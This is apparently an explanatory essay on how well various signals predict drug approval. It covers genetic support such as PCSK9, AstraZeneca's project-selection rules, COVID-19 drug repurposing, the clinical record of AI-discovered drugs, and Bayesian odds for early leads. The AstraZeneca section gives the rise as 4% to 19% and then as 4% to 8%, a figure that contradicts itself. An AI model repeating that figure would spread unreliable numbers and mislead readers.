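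The best-known success of genetic evidence is PCSK9, a protein that raises LDL cholesterol. People with damaging variants in its gene have lower LDL and less coronary artery disease. Doctors also found a patient with no working PCSK9 and no major health problems, which suggested that a drug could safely block the protein completely. Regulators later approved two drugs that block PCSK9, evolocumab and alirocumab, which lowered LDL and prevented coronary disease in trials. Daghlas and Gill call PCSK9 an outlier, so most leads with genetic support are unlikely to do as well.

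A variant also usually makes a small change from birth, whereas a drug makes a large one, perhaps starting at age 60. Genetic studies could therefore correctly identify E as a cause of scarring even if treatment at 60 comes too late.

### How much genetic support helps

Nelson, Tipney and colleagues (2015), in *The support of human genetic evidence for approved drug indications*, were the first to estimate the effect across the industry. They counted pairs of a target and a disease, so several drugs with the same target and disease counted once. A pair had genetic support if researchers had linked the target's gene to that disease or a very similar trait. The measure, which later studies call relative success, is:

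Relative success = share of supported pairs that succeed / share of unsupported pairs that succeed

From Phase I to approval, Nelson and colleagues put it at 2.0, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 2.4.

*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis with a decade of new genetic data and 29,476 target–disease pairs. It estimated that drug programs with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without. This estimate isn't independent of the first, because the two papers share two authors and took their drug records from the same commercial database.

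An example with 1,000 programmes entering Phase I shows what 2.6 means. At the rate in Chancellor's data, 67 of them win approval. About 7% of the pairs that reached trials had genetic support, so I assume that 70 of the programmes do.

| | Programmes | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| With genetic support | 70 | 11 | 15.7% |
| Without | 930 | 56 | 6.0% |

Of the 70 supported programmes, 59 fail. Most of the approved drugs have no genetic support, so its absence is only a mild warning.

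Success rates are higher when analysts count pairs, because a pair succeeds if any one of its drugs does. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues, 2026) reports a relative success of 2.76 and an odds ratio of 3.62 for support from genome-wide studies. Those figures imply that about 33% of supported pairs and 12% of unsupported pairs led to an approved drug.

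Genetic support helps most in Phases II and III, which test whether a drug works, and it helps more in some diseases than in others. Minikel and colleagues found a relative success above 2 in 11 of 17 disease areas, and above 3 in haematology, metabolic, respiratory and endocrine disease. They suspect that relative success is lower where many drugs only treat symptoms. A painkiller can relieve arthritis without acting on its cause, so there is no reason to expect the gene for the painkiller's target to be linked to arthritis. The team could not test this explanation directly because too few drugs were labelled by whether they treat symptoms or the underlying disease.

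### Can others reproduce the figure?

*ct-validation* (Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues, October 2026) presents free software that repeats the calculation. Using the same genetic and drug data but a different system for matching diseases, they got 2.72, compared with the published 2.63. Using genetic evidence from open sources instead, they got 2.65. The figure therefore doesn't depend on one team's code or choice of genetic data.

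It does depend on the trial data. The table shows the results when the genetic evidence came from open sources.

| Source of trial data | Relative success | Without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Citeline's commercial database | 2.65 | 2.55 |
| One curated open source | 2.92 | 2.34 |
| Several open sources pooled | 1.52 | 1.31 |

The pooled data gave a much lower figure mainly because they listed far more diseases for each drug. On the broader of two disease lists, 36% of unsupported pairs counted as approved, compared with 14% on the narrower list. At a 36% rate, relative success cannot exceed 2.8 even if every supported pair succeeds. Kostiuk and colleagues think pooling loses precision, which is plausible, but their result shows how much the estimate depends on careful records.

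The originally published ratios for the three steps from Phase I to approval are 1.08, 1.57 and 1.28, which multiply to about 2.2, less than the published overall ratio of 2.6. The two would match exactly if every programme had finished, so the gap must come from how the calculation treats programmes that are still running. For a new programme, "two to three times" is a safer summary than 2.6.

### Which genetic evidence is strongest?

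The strongest support comes from Mendelian diseases, which are caused by variants in a single gene. Minikel and colleagues found a relative success of 3.7 for these diseases. The ratio is lower for hits from genome-wide studies, probably in part because a hit marks a stretch of DNA that may contain several genes. Relative success rose with confidence in the choice of gene.

Ji, Kerrebijn and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery*, tested three ways of choosing the causal gene on 992 target–disease pairs. The simplest picks the gene nearest to the strongest variant, and those genes had 3.8 times the odds of becoming approved targets. A machine-learning score did no better, with 3.4 times the odds. The third method, which looks for a gene whose activity varies with the same variant, did not predict approval. When it disagreed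 with the nearest-gene rule, only 1 of its 34 choices was an approved target.

The machine-learning score was trained partly on known drug targets, which would tend to make it favour successful ones. The nearest-gene rule involves no training, yet it predicts approval just as well. This suggests that the training alone doesn't explain why genetic evidence predicts approval. But Ji and colleagues caution that companies may have picked some targets because they were the nearest gene.

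Hits are more useful when the variant changes the protein. Tsepilov and colleagues report an odds ratio of 6.0 for these hits and 3.1 for others. The odds ratio rose to 10.3 when the gene was also linked to two to five areas of medicine. They describe pairs that meet both conditions as ten times more likely to produce an approved drug, but that confuses odds with probability, and their own estimate of relative success is 4.8. Even this is probably too high, because they chose these criteria after comparing many subgroups in the same data.

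The size of the genetic effect, by contrast, matters little. Minikel and colleagues found that variants with large effects on disease predicted success no better than those with small effects. A variant's effect on disease depends partly on how much it changes the protein, which has nothing to do with how good a target the protein is. If a variant reduces E's activity by 5% and the risk of scarring by 2%, a drug that blocks 80% of E's activity could have a far larger effect. The GLP-1 drugs succeeded even though the genome-wide support for their target consists only of variants with modest effects.

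### Does genetic support predict success, or follow it?

Companies developed the GLP-1 drugs long before anyone found those variants. Minikel and colleagues report that most genetic support likewise appeared only after the drug programme had begun. The few programmes inspired by genetics were mainly for Mendelian diseases. If a successful drug prompts scientists to study its target's gene, the success could produce the genetic support rather than the other way round.

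In *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, King, Davis and Degner (2019) tested this possibility. They took the genetic links that Nelson's team had recorded by 2013 and checked what happened to the drug programmes over the next five years. Target-disease pairs with Mendelian support were still more likely to move from Phase II to Phase III, even after King and colleagues removed targets that already had an approved drug for a similar disease.

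Genome-wide support did much worse. It did not clearly improve a pair's chances in any of the new datasets, and in one it was associated with less success in Phase II. When King and colleagues combined all the old and new data, the overall effect was positive again, and for variants likely to alter a protein it was close to the Mendelian effect. They also found that a target was less likely to win approval for a disease if its gene was linked only to very different diseases.

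The later studies had much more data and found a clear effect of genome-wide support, but they looked back at programmes that already had results. So there is fairly good evidence that Mendelian support predicts success, and weaker evidence that ordinary genome-wide hits do. Genome-wide studies scan every gene, so a drug's fame is unlikely to produce a hit for its target, but supported targets may differ from others in ways that nobody has adjusted for. Daghlas and Gill suggested that a fairer test would come from trials, still running in 2023, of whether blocking the inflammatory protein IL-6 prevents heart disease, as genetic studies predict.

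More such tests should follow, because the main genetic evidence for a target now tends to appear before the first drug approval rather than after it. Falaguera, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal trends in evidence supporting novel drug target discovery*, found this shift from around 2015 when they dated the evidence behind 433 targets that first had an approved drug after 2000. But progress will be slow, since programmes inspired by genetics took an average of 13 years to get from the discovery to the first trial.

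Falaguera and colleagues found genetic evidence for only 17% of the 433 targets, whereas *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* reports that about 60% of recently approved drugs have genetic support. Such figures can include looser links, such as an association with a related trait, and *Integration of genetic evidence to identify approved drug targets* warns that counting these risks confirmation bias. A high share among approved drugs also means little unless it is compared with the share among failed drugs, counted by the same rules.

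A link between a gene and a disease doesn't make the gene a good drug target. In type 2 diabetes, 4 of the 19 genes behind Mendelian forms are targets of approved drugs. Of the 862 genes found by genome-wide studies, only 3 are targets of approved drugs without also having Mendelian support. Most of the others have probably never had a drug aimed at them, so this isn't a failure rate. Across all diseases, companies have taken only about 1% of genetically supported gene-disease pairs into trials.

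### AstraZeneca's selection rules

AstraZeneca changed how it chose projects in 2011, after several years of below-average results. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) describes the new rules, which require the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. The share of the company's drug candidates that made it from selection to the end of Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. Few drugs can get that far in five years, so the 19% presumably combines the success rates of different drugs at different phases.

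Some of AstraZeneca's improvement may have been a return to normal. If 69% of candidates reach human trials and 10.4% of those win approval, as in the estimates by Paul and Hay, an average company would have had a success rate of about 7%, or slightly more if success means completing Phase III. The rise from 4% to 8% would only have brought AstraZeneca level with its competitors. *The endless frontier?* reports that failure rates across the industry also fell at every stage of development, though the change in Phase III was not statistically significant.

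The choice of projects may explain some of the rest. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) pointed out that the results came from well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that new biology would be a harder test. The people who reported the improvement were AstraZeneca employees and shareholders. The rules probably still helped, since the rise to 19% seems too large for these factors alone to explain. But the company changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its results which rule mattered most.

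AstraZeneca's older projects allow a small test of the rule about targets. According to *Assessing drug target suitability using TargetMine*, 73% of the company's Phase II projects with a genetic link were successful or still active, compared with 43% of the others. There were only 38 projects, and Nelson and colleagues calculate that the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the right target was still a sensible priority, because *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome* reports that 88% of the company's project failures in late Phase II were due to lack of efficacy.

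### Other signs of a good lead

**Selecting patients.** In the 2021 report by BIO and Citeline, programmes that used a biomarker to select patients had a 15.9% likelihood of approval from Phase I, compared with 7.6% for the rest. Enrolling only the patients a drug can help makes its benefit easier to detect. Some of the difference, though, probably arises because companies can choose a suitable biomarker only for diseases they already understand fairly well.

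**Rare diseases.** The same report gives a likelihood of approval of 17.0% for rare diseases and 7.9% overall. Many rare diseases have a single genetic cause, so this advantage overlaps with the advantage from genetic support. Regulators may also accept smaller trials when there are few patients and no other treatment, which improves the odds of approval without making the biology more certain. Minikel and colleagues found that rare-disease programmes did not account for the high success rate of Mendelian targets.

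**Proven targets.** About four-fifths of the drugs the FDA approves each year act on a target that an earlier drug had already used, according to Falaguera and colleagues. To calculate a success rate, we would also need to know how many failed drugs had such targets. Tsepilov and colleagues found that, among pairs with genetic support, an earlier approval for a different disease added no clear benefit (an odds ratio of 4.1, against 3.6 for all supported pairs). An earlier success in the same disease should help much more, because it shows that the mechanism works in those patients, although the new drug then has to compete with the old one.

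**Reaching the target in people.** Of the seven amyloid antibodies, only some of those that removed plaque clearly helped patients. Seven drugs are too few to estimate how much this kind of evidence raises a drug's chances, but arithmetic suggests a limit. If one drug in four fails to block its target properly, confirming that a drug does block it raises its chances by a third. The drug may still fail because the target doesn't matter to the disease.

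**Independent replication.** A second positive result can make a finding much more likely to be true, as in the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, but a true finding may still not lead to a drug. Nobody seems to have estimated how much replication raises the chance of approval.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks these signs by measured effect. Only the first has clear support from trials conducted after researchers had recorded the evidence.

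| Kind of evidence | Chance of approval, relative to other programmes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Target's gene causes a Mendelian form of the disease | 3.7 times (Minikel and colleagues) | Association, partly confirmed by later trials |
| Genome-wide hit that changes the protein | About 3.7 times (calculated from the odds ratio of 6.0) | Association |
| Any genetic support | 2.0–2.6 times | Association |
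| Any genome-wide hit | 1.9–2.8 times | Association, not confirmed by later trials |
| Rare disease | 2.2 times the average | Association |
| Patients selected by biomarker | 2.1 times | Association |
| Target already approved for another disease | No clear gain beyond genetic support | Association |
| Drug engages its target in people | Not measured | A few cases and arithmetic |
| Independent replication | Not measured | Arithmetic |

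These ratios should not be multiplied together, because the three signs overlap heavily and the second and third add much less than their separate ratios suggest. For a drug that treats a rare Mendelian disease and is tested in patients selected by a genetic test, multiplying would give 3.7 × 2.2 × 2.1, or about 17 times the usual chance of approval. With a base rate of 6.7%, that would be an impossible probability of 115%.

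## Do leads found by computer or AI fail less often?

Drugs found by computer or AI seem to fail less often in Phase I, but in Phase II they have so far failed about as often as other drugs, and too few have finished Phase III to give a rate. This pattern fits the way companies have most often used AI, which is to design molecules for known targets. That can make a drug safer or better absorbed, but it doesn't make the target any more relevant to the disease.

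### Four jobs for a computer

A company working on the liver enzyme E could use a computer in at least four ways. Software could pick out E by comparing thousands of proteins in scarred and healthy livers. It could design a molecule that blocks E, or search existing drugs for one that might treat liver scarring. A language model could read the literature and propose how E causes the scarring.

| Job | What a good result supports | What remains open |
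|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | The mechanism may operate in patients, if the data came from patients | Whether a drug can safely act on the target |
| Design a molecule for a known target | A drug that regulators could approve is possible | Whether the target matters in the disease |
| Find a new use for an old drug | People can tolerate the drug | Whether it helps in the new disease at a tolerable dose |
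| Propose a hypothesis | Nothing, until somebody tests it | Everything |

None of these jobs shows that an experimental result will recur, because that takes a second experiment.

Roland reports that among AI-enabled programmes at small companies, the largest group used AI to design the molecule, typically for a known target. A smaller group used it to find the target, and only a few did both. Success rates for "AI drugs" are therefore mainly evidence about molecule design.

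### Old drugs for COVID-19

The search for new uses of old drugs had its largest test in 2020, when laboratories around the world looked for existing drugs that might stop the coronavirus. By 2021 they had reported 1,974 drugs and experimental compounds that were active against it in the laboratory (Tummino, Rezelj and colleagues, 2021, *Drug-induced phospholipidosis confounds drug repurposing for SARS-CoV-2*). Almost all act on human proteins, so it was odd that so many seemed to work against a new virus.

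Tummino and colleagues first hypothesized that the drugs stopped the virus by binding to human proteins called sigma receptors. Several of the active drugs bind to these receptors, which seemed to affect infection. But when the team tested more than 50 molecules, those that bound the receptors tightly were not consistently better at stopping the virus. The active molecules shared a positive charge and dissolved more readily in fat than in water. Drugs like this can build up inside cells and disrupt how the cells process fats, a side effect called phospholipidosis. The virus copies itself inside fatty membranes, so this side effect could slow it down in a dish.

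Several results supported this explanation. The more phospholipidosis a drug caused, the less virus the cells contained. The team picked four more drugs because other scientists had reported that they caused phospholipidosis, and all four were antiviral. In 12 published screens, 60% of the 310 active drugs had the suspect chemical properties, and 34% also resembled a known cause of phospholipidosis.

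The team gave four of the most potent of these drugs to mice before infecting the animals. The drugs had little effect on the virus, even though they reached concentrations in the lungs that should have been high enough to reduce it. Remdesivir, which probably does not work through phospholipidosis, reduced the virus by a factor of 100 to 1,000. By then, drugs likely to cause phospholipidosis were in 316 clinical trials, whose cost Tummino and colleagues roughly estimate at more than $6 billion.

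Diesendorf, Roll and colleagues (2023), in *Drug-induced phospholipidosis is not correlated with the inhibition of SARS-CoV-2*, dispute the mechanism. They report that fluoxetine, an antidepressant, stopped the virus in human lung slices and a human lung cell line. Chloroquine, a malaria drug, failed in the lung cells even though it causes phospholipidosis, so the two drugs probably act differently. Whichever explanation is right, activity in one cell line poorly predicted activity in patients, and a cheap second test would have caught many of the false leads. One such test has since become easier, because *Experimental and machine learning-based exploration of repurposed drugs* describes a model, built from tests of more than 5,000 drugs, that predicts which ones will cause phospholipidosis.

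More than half of the 316 trials tested chloroquine or its close relative hydroxychloroquine. Both drugs had suppressed the virus in monkey kidney cells, and in March 2020 the FDA authorised them for emergency use. RECOVERY, a large British trial in hospital patients, assigned 1,561 people to hydroxychloroquine and 3,155 to usual care. Within 28 days, 27.0% of the hydroxychloroquine group and 25.0% of the usual-care group had died. Allowing for the margin of error, hydroxychloroquine could have reduced deaths by at most about 3%. The FDA withdrew its authorisation in June 2020.

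One lead from a computer did succeed. In February 2020, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI used its software to pick baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible COVID-19 treatment because it might both keep the virus out of cells and calm inflammation. In the RECOVERY trial, 12% of patients who received baricitinib died, compared with 14% of those who did not, and the FDA approved it for COVID-19 in 2022. It probably helps mainly by calming the immune system, as does the steroid dexamethasone, which doctors adopted without AI. Nobody kept a register of all the drugs that computers proposed for COVID-19, so their success rate is unknown.

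### The clinical record

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues made the first count of AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies founded around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. The consulting firm BCG presented the count in Meier, Markey and van Langen's *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* The results below are from *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, which summarises the count.

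| | Phase I success | Phase II success | Phase III success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga and colleagues, to 2023 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | – |
| Roland, most recent three years | 75% | Level with similar companies | Too few to analyse |
| All drugs (Chancellor, 2014–2023) | 47.3% | 28.0% | 55.0% |

Ten drugs are too few to show that the 40% success rate is better than Chancellor's 28%. Four successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. It would take roughly 115 finished Phase II programmes to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 40% from one of 28%. Jayatunga and colleagues used a higher historical average, of about 40%, and so concluded that AI drugs had done no better than others in Phase II.

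The Phase I result is stronger, since even the low end of its margin of error (about 68%) is above the usual rate. But the count included old drugs that AI had matched to new uses, and such drugs have often already passed safety tests. These repurposed drugs dominated the AI pipeline before 2020 and made up around 15% of it by 2023. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies apply the "AI-discovered" label loosely and reported many of the results themselves. If companies announce successes promptly but failures late or never, the success rate will look higher than it is.

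Roland's figures avoid some of these problems. IQVIA checked that each programme had used AI and compared the results with those of other small companies, and the advantage in Phase I remained. Roland points out that if AI were just pushing weak drugs through Phase I, more of them should fail in Phase II, which has not happened. He cautions that the sample is still fairly small.

If the 75% Phase I success rate holds up and AI-enabled programmes do no better than average after that, their likelihood of approval would be 10.6%, compared with 6.7% at Chancellor's rates. That would be a worthwhile gain, though about nine in ten programmes would still fail. Some of the gain may reflect business decisions, because a company that has told investors its platform works may be reluctant to stop a drug after Phase I.

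These rates are weak evidence about what current AI systems can do. A drug that finishes Phase II today usually started as a project several years ago, and AI has improved greatly since then.

### Individual drugs

| Drug | What the computer did | Test in people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Found the target and designed the molecule | Phase IIa, 71 patients with lung scarring | Improvement at the highest dose; Phase III began in 2026 |
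| Zasocitinib | Helped to design a molecule for a known target | Phase III, psoriasis | Beat an approved rival; FDA application planned |
| REC-994 | Found a new use for an old compound | Phase II, 62 patients with malformed blood vessels in the brain | Limited efficacy; dropped |
| VRG50635 | Identified it as a candidate for ALS | Early-stage trial | Went no further |
| DSP-1181 | Helped to design the molecule | Phase I | Dropped despite a good safety profile |
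| SGR-2921 | Helped to design the molecule | Phase I, leukaemia | Halted after two deaths |

Rentosertib is the most informative of these because AI contributed both the target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, tested it in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that the 71 patients, at 21 sites in China, tolerated it well and that higher doses worked better. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 ml more air in one breath than at the start, according to IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services to drug makers. Patients on placebo lost about 20 ml.

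But only 18 patients received that dose, and the two groups' margins of error overlapped. The lithium trial in ALS had a similar number of patients and a more dramatic result, which a larger trial did not confirm. According to the rentosertib paper, AI drugs had failed in Phase II about as often as other drugs.

Zasocitinib has gone further, beating an approved drug in a Phase III psoriasis trial in June 2026. Its owner, Takeda, planned to apply to the FDA within the fiscal year. But people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. According to IntuitionLabs, Nimbus and Schrödinger discovered it in work that began in about 2016, using physics-based modelling, which calculates how tightly a molecule should bind to a protein. They also chose a target that others had already validated. If zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, AI has a Phase III success, but the drug is evidence that computers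 can help design good molecules, not that they can choose good targets.

Good modelling of how a drug binds its target doesn't rule out harm elsewhere in the body. IntuitionLabs reports that Schrödinger stopped developing SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two deaths that investigators linked to the treatment.

Another candidate for the label is a personalised cancer treatment from Merck and Moderna, which *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) calls perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI. People devised the approach, and an algorithm selects the targets in each patient's tumour. The companies have announced that the treatment met its goals in Phase III.

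The failures had various causes. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists REC-994 among several setbacks. Exscientia, for example, stopped a cancer project after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type had little effect. Bilodeau (2026) notes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that VRG50635, from Verge Genomics, never got past an early trial. The discontinuation of DSP-1181 may tell us little about the molecule, since *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* says that such decisions often involve competition and strategy as well as efficacy.

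### Why Phase II matters most

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the record so far to AI having become good at producing the well-behaved molecules that pass Phase I without yet reducing the uncertainty about which targets matter. That uncertainty shows up in Phase II.

In a 2026 paper in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery, Andreas Bender, Scannell and colleagues give AI less credit for the Phase I results. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, they argue that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety and absorption problems are less likely anyway. If so, programmes without AI that worked on equally familiar targets should also do well in Phase I. IQVIA matched companies by size, but Roland does not mention matching them by target, so the comparison can't settle whether this explanation is right.

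The paper's main argument is about where AI could do the most good. Shaywitz (2026), a co-author of the paper, explains in *AI in Drug R&D* that the team modelled similar improvements in speed, cost and success rates across drug development. Higher success rates in trials, especially around Phase II, had the largest effect. A simpler calculation with Chancellor's rates gives the same ranking for the three phases.

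| Change | Approvals per 1,000 programmes |
|---|---|
| None | 67 |
| Phase I success rises by 10 percentage points | 81 |
| Phase II success rises by 10 percentage points | 91 |
| Phase III success rises by 10 percentage points | 79 |

A 10-point improvement in the success rate yields the largest gain in Phase II, because the rate there is lowest and the proportional increase is therefore largest. Improving Phase II also requires fewer trials than improving Phase I. Raising Phase I success to 75% would yield 106 approvals, but companies would have to put 750 drugs through Phase II instead of 473. Raising Phase II success from 28% to about 44% would yield the same number of approvals without any additional Phase II programmes.

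Much of the work on AI in drug discovery is about finding molecules that bind to a target. Shaywitz compares this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight, because chemists have plenty of binding data and can check a prediction quickly. Public databases already list more than a million molecules with some biological activity, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. Finding more such molecules faster may do little to bring more drugs to market.

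Bender and colleagues also object to how developers evaluate their models. Two models can have the same overall accuracy even though one is better at finding the few compounds worth pursuing and the other at rejecting dangerous ones. The researchers would rather know whether a model changes a decision, such as which compound a company advances or which weak project it stops. This standard is sensible, but few companies publish enough about their decisions for outsiders to apply it.

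### Could AI choose better targets?

Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who founded the drug company insitro, agrees about the problem but is more hopeful about the solution. According to insitro's summary of her essay, she argues that the industry has been making "better keys" for the "wrong locks", meaning better drugs for the wrong biological targets. She expects AI to transform medicine eventually, but only after scientists have measured much more human biology. Her company looks for targets this way, so she has an interest in the conclusion.

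Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a companion to the essay, estimates how much experimental data is missing. Humans have about 19,400 protein-coding genes and at least several hundred cell types. Switching off each gene in each cell type would take around ten million experiments, not counting different doses, diseases or combinations of genes. Existing data cover roughly a thousandth of that, and most come from a few dozen laboratory cell lines.

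AI succeeded at predicting protein structures with less data than this because proteins fold in much the same way in all species, so scientists could pool findings from bacteria, mice and people. They cannot do the same for brain diseases. For example, the two most widely used mouse models of Alzheimer's disease reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes found in patients.

In *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, Greka (2026) also sees target choice as the bottleneck. She proposes training AI to predict how human cells respond to any disturbance that causes disease, then looking for mechanisms that several diseases share, so that one drug might treat more than one of them. Robert Nelsen, a biotech investor, told Primack and Rychlewski that AI would "fundamentally disrupt the industry" once it had enough data on cells and populations. The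 chemist Derek Lowe, whom they also quote, doubts that anyone knows how to clean the existing data for this purpose, or whether it can be done.

Both sides could be right about different kinds of data. The case for better target choice is strongest when the data come from people, because genetic support from human populations is already associated with higher success rates. It is weaker when a model learns from cell lines, because searching more candidates helps little if success in those cells hardly predicts success in patients.

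Even if AI chooses better targets, the results will take years to appear. Deep Phenotype estimates that AI could cut 12 to 18 months from the nine years between choosing a candidate and launching a drug. Doctors need most of the remaining time to treat patients and see what happens. The delay also slows learning, because a system that proposes targets may have to wait for a Phase II trial to get feedback, while one that designs molecules can get it from the laboratory within days or weeks.

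An AI that is good at finding new targets might have a higher failure rate than one that designs drugs for old targets. About a quarter of the drug–target pairs in development in 2024 involved 37 targets, each with 50 or more drugs, and the number of new targets entering the pipeline had fallen from around 100 a year to 30. A company that avoids these crowded targets takes on more biological risk. Its record would look worse than the industry average, even if its targets were better than the new targets chosen by people. The fairest comparison would be with other programmes for equally new targets.

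For now, AI is adding drug candidates faster than anyone can test them. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) describes Phase II trials as a bottleneck, however quickly candidates reach them. It draws on an essay by Bruce Booth, an investor who believes in AI for biology but expects the extra candidates to lower the industry's productivity in the near term. Companies would then have to drop more candidates for lack of money or room in the market, including some that would have worked.

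### Hypotheses proposed by AI

AI systems also propose hypotheses for laboratories to test. Judging these proposals requires knowing how many the laboratory tried for each success, but reports often leave this out or give only a relative figure. *Active learning framework leveraging transcriptomics identifies modulators of disease phenotypes* describes a system that uses data on gene activity to pick compounds likely to change how cells behave. In two searches involving blood cells, the system increased the share of compounds with the desired effect by a factor of 13 to 17. Feeding laboratory results back into it doubled the share again. If 1 compound in 200 would normally work, a 15-fold increase would mean about 1 in 13. That would save a lot of screening, although these hits show only an effect in cells.

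Drug Target Review lists other AI designs that have passed laboratory tests, such as an antimicrobial peptide that worked in infected mice and CRISPR enzymes with 50 times the usual activity. It adds that a peptide effective in mice is still far from being a drug.

In *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan and colleagues (2025) asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system built on language models, for new targets for treating liver scarring, the disease in the example of enzyme E. It suggested three kinds of protein that help control which genes are active. The team tested drugs against all three in small clumps of human liver tissue grown from stem cells, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring. Two out of three is an impressive rate for exploratory hypotheses, but it applies only to the system's top choices, because the system generates many ideas and ranks them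 before presenting the best. A critic quoted in New Scientist also objected that scientists already knew that drugs of this kind reduce scarring. That makes the proposals less original, but it doesn't make them less likely to be right.

The novelty of a more recent find is also disputed. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which bacteria use against viruses. CNN reported in October, in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that nobody yet knew what the system does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that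 people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

If two groups found the same system independently, it would be more likely to be real, but that would not bring it much closer to medical use, because somebody still has to work out its function. Estimating how often such searches succeed would require a count of everything else the 950 agents proposed and how much of it survived testing.

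## How much weight does an early lead deserve?

A lead that rests on one experiment in cells has perhaps a 1% chance of becoming an approved drug, though reasonable assumptions give anything from 0.1% to 4%. The chance is about 7% for a drug entering Phase I, 14% for one entering Phase II and 50% for one entering Phase III. How strongly to believe a lead and how far to pursue it are separate questions, because even a 1% chance can justify a cheap test.

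### From a base rate to a probability

To judge a lead, a reader first has to decide whether the claim is that the finding will replicate, that the mechanism operates in patients, or that the drug will be approved, because each claim has its own base rate. The reader then chooses a reference class of past cases and looks up how often the same claim turned out to be true. That rate serves as the prior probability, which the reader adjusts for anything known about this lead that the rate doesn't already reflect.

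Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment and is simplest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 20/80, or 0.25.

Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

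The formula for positive predictive value is this rule applied to a significant result. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 50% divided by 5%, or 10. Multiplying the initial odds of 0.053 by 10 gives odds of 0.53, or a probability of 34%, as before.

A second piece of evidence brings a second likelihood ratio to multiply by, provided that it doesn't share the errors of the first.

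### A drug in clinical trials

The odds form shows how much passing each trial phase raises the odds of approval. At Chancellor's phase rates, all programmes that eventually win approval pass Phase I, as do 44% of those that eventually fail, so the likelihood ratio for passing it is 1/0.44, or about 2.3. Of the programmes that enter Phase II and never win approval, only 16% pass that phase, so the likelihood ratio for passing it is about 6.2.

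| Stage reached | Likelihood ratio | Odds of approval | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters Phase I | – | 0.07 | 6.7% |
| Passes Phase I | 2.3 | 0.16 | 14.1% |
| Passes Phase II | 6.2 | 1.02 | 50.5% |

Now suppose that the drug against E enters Phase I with genetic support, which makes a programme about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as one without it. Multiplying 6.7% by 2.6 gives 17.4%, but this is a mistake. The 2.6 compares supported programmes with unsupported ones, and the 6.7% is an average of both. If 7% of programmes have support and x is the success rate of the rest, then:

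0.93x + 0.07 × 2.6x = 6.7%

Like the earlier example of 1,000 programmes, this gives rates of 6.0% without support and 15.7% with it. The mistake is small here because so few programmes have support. If half of them did, the true rates would be 3.7% and 9.7%, but the wrong method would still give 17.4% for those with support.

The 7% is an assumption, but changing it has little effect on the result. Minikel and colleagues found support for 7.3% of all the target–disease pairs they studied and 4.8% of those active in Phases I to III. Using 4.8% would raise the chance for a supported programme only to 16.2%. Changing the ratio has a larger effect, since the older estimate of 2.0 would lower that chance to 12.5%.

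Drugs with genetic support are more likely to reach Phase III, so the base rate at that stage already reflects much of their advantage. The published ratio for the step from Phase III to approval is 1.28. The average chance of approval at Phase III is 50.5%. If about 11% of the drugs entering Phase III have genetic support, those drugs have roughly a 63% chance of approval, compared with 49% for the others. Multiplying the 50.5% average by the full ratio of 2.6 would give an impossible 131%.

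### A lead from one cell experiment

Suppose we know only that blocking E in a dish of liver cells reduced the production of scar tissue, with a p-value of 0.03. The easiest claim to judge is that the result would recur if the experiment were repeated. In the cancer replication project, 54% of the effects from experiments without animals were significant again. In the Brazilian project, 20% of all experiments were significant again. An estimate of 20% to 55% for the chance that this result would recur seems fair.

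The chance of an approved drug takes more steps, and most of the inputs are guesses.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that blocking E helps patients, before the experiment | 1% | 3% | 5% | Guess |
| Likelihood ratio of the cell result | 2 | 3 | 5 | Guess |
| The same chance, after the experiment | 2% | 8% | 21% | Calculated |
| Chance that a project reaches human trials | 35% | 35% | 35% | Industry estimate |
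| Chance of approval from there, if blocking E helps patients | 20% | 35% | 50% | Guess |
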